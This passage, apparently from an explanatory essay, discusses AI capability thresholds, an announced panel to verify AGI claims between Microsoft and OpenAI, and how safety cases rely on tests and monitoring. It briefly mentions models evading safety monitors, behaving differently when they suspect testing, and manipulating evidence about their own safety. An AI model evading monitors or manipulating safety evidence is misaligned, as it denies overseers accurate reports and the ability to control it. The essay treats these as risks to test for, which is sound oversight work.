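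Kaplan would combine a measure of ability after all training with direct tests of whether models can evade safety monitors and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the figures. This covers more of what a threshold is meant to capture, but it brings back two problems that measuring loss largely avoids. Testers may fail to elicit a model's full ability, and tests become too easy as models improve.

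### The panel that was to verify AGI

Companies have also tied payments to AGI itself. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified such a claim. The companies didn't explain in the announcement what test the panel would use. They revised their agreement in April 2026, and OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030 regardless of its technological progress.

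The panel would have had a harder job than someone applying a safety threshold, because it would have had to decide what general intelligence is, or at least which definition the companies meant. If their contract had named a test battery and a pass mark, the panel would only have had to check the scores. Without such a definition, OpenAI and Microsoft could have accepted every test result and still disagreed about whether the system had general intelligence.

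The incentives were also opposite. OpenAI stood to gain if the panel found that a model was AGI, since the payments would end. A developer usually gains if it finds that a model is below a safety threshold, since that avoids delay and expense. An outside examiner should therefore have looked hardest for inflated scores in the AGI case, and should look hardest for poor elicitation in the safety case.

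### Evidence in a safety case

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The easiest one to make is that the model can't cause the harm in question. Anthropic expects to rely on this argument at first, while the risk that its models will commit serious sabotage is barely plausible, and to need other support as the models improve.

One reliable demonstration of the dangerous ability defeats this argument. Showing that the model looked the answer up or followed shallow rules doesn't restore it. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards will stop people from using the ability, or that the model won't use it unprompted.

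Failed tests support only the claim that this model, with these tools and this much effort, couldn't do these tasks more than a certain fraction of the time. The claim is more convincing if the same examiners, using the same methods, got the model's best performance on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. A better adapter may make the claim false, even if the model itself stays the same. A few simple tests may be enough for a model that is plainly weaker than others already in wide use, and the EU's code allows for that.

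Evidence from inside a model can support the claim that a test was fair, for example by showing that the model behaves the same when researchers suppress its suspicion that it is being tested. It can also help with forecasts if it shows that the model has learned a general method rather than a list of answers. A low loss is a reason to test a model more thoroughly, but models with a high loss still need testing.

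Once a developer can no longer argue that a model lacks the ability, it has to rely more on monitoring. A monitor can stop a dangerous act however the model arrived at it, so the developer doesn't need to know whether the model reasoned or remembered. But the developer does need to show that the model can't evade the monitor, which is another claim about what the model can't do. That claim is at least narrower, because examiners can attack a particular monitor repeatedly to see whether anything gets through.

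AI systems may also do much of the research behind the safety case. Anthropic's policy recommends that, once models can automate this research, developers consider whether the models have manipulated the evidence about their own safety.
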